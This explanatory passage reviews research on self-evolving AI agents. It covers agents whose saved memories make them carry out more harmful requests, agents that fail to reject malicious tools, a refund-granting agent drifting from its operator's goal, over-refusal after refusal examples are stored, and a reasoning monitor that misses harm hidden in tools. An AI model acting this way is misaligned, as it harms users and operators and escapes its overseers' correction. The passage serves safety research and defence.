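The longer context might have caused the coding agent's decline, regardless of what the notes contained. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with agents that built up memories from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests. A control condition replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each agent carried out.

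| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories must explain most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues think this is because notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done but never when to refuse. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, and none of the seven models tested recovered its original level of safety as it gained experience. Saving examples of refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

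*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update themselves with copies that could not. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, an agent did five ordinary tasks and could revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. It then took five safety tests with updating switched off. Across three models, the updated agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies. But they failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the copies failed none.

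That zero largely reflects how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tests that the copies passed, then rewrote them to find versions that only the updated agents would fail. Across all the versions they tried, the updated agents failed 32% and the copies 24%. This gap is a better estimate of the effect of updating, but it may still overstate the effect in ordinary work because the researchers were looking for failures. The failures are realistic enough to take seriously. In one, an agent wrote itself a tool that removed private details only when asked, when it should have removed them by default.

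Freezing a language-model agent's weights does not preserve the behaviour its developer tested if the agent can still save notes and tools, because anything it saves can affect later tasks. Attackers can also use those notes and tools to influence the agent. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents that looked for new tools online failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

### Who may change the goal?

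An agent that learns from feedback can also start pursuing a goal its operator didn't approve. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds that nobody requested, pleasing customers at the operator's expense. The researchers wrote 40 test cases with histories containing shortcuts like this one, and leading models of 2025 followed the shortcut more than 60% of the time. Real histories may contain fewer such shortcuts.

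According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), success on one task shows that an update is useful but does not authorise the agent to use it more widely. The system can adopt, revise, ignore or quarantine the update. For example, a user's wish for shorter answers could go straight into that user's memory, while a new refund rule should wait for the operator's approval and a change to safety limits should wait for the developer's.

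OpenAI divides authority similarly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits. Operators, which OpenAI calls developers, direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI also recently changed the goal itself. On October 29, 2026, about ten weeks after the August update, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

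Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this order of authority essentially unchanged. However, the instruction to control and report an action's side effects used to be at the highest level, which only OpenAI can change, and a user can now override it. Under a new section, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown. The new version also covers users who may later change their minds. A model can help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

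Publishing a new goal does not change a frozen model. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect its new model guidelines and that the company is exploring new training methods. Learning continually from users' ratings would not close this gap, because the ratings contain no information about what OpenAI wrote. It could widen the gap if users preferred the old behaviour.

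### Safeguards for updates

Developers can test an update against the current version before they rely on it. In *Conservative Meta-Agent Search*, Alzahrani (2026) simulated a team of AI agents that manages investments. Each month, a language model proposes changes to the team, such as adding a member. The system runs the old and new teams on identical data and accepts a change only if the gain, after allowing for noise, exceeds a set margin. The new team then works with limited authority alongside the old one, and the system switches back if certain warning signs appear. The language model can't edit the risk limits, the acceptance test or the rules for switching back.

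In 3.4% of updates, the system accepted a change whose real gain was no larger than the margin, against a target of 5%. A stricter rerun gave 4.8%. If these errors are independent, a 3.4% rate gives a 56% chance of at least one in two years of monthly updates. Many would be nearly harmless, but the acceptance test leaves out some measures of severe loss, so a dangerous change could also pass. Alzahrani tested the method only in simulation, so the results don't show how well it would protect a live system.

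A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first. Its main weakness is that it can miss rare failures. If n conversations pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free conversations. Somebody also has to be able to recognise the failure, and the users in the small trial of the flattering GPT-4o did not.

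Behdin and colleagues also recommend keeping a fallback policy ready. The previous version is a good fallback if the update caused the problem, but a poor one if the environment has changed. In the Rusting Pendulum, for example, the old checkpoints could no longer raise the rod. A robot in that position may do better to stop and call for help. Rolling back a language-model agent also means restoring its old notes, instructions and tools, because switching to an earlier model doesn't remove a faulty tool.

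Behdin and colleagues also recommend altering the environment on purpose during development by changing rewards, distorting observations or simulating drift. This can reveal a brittle agent before users do, but they give no evidence that agents that pass such tests do better in deployment. In their safety experiments, Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests of harmful household requests after every 20 steps of new experience. Operators of agents with memory could do the same with little extra work.

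Monitoring can catch some of what these tests miss. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer is sent. In a test on Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code it calls, so each new tool also needs to be tested directly.
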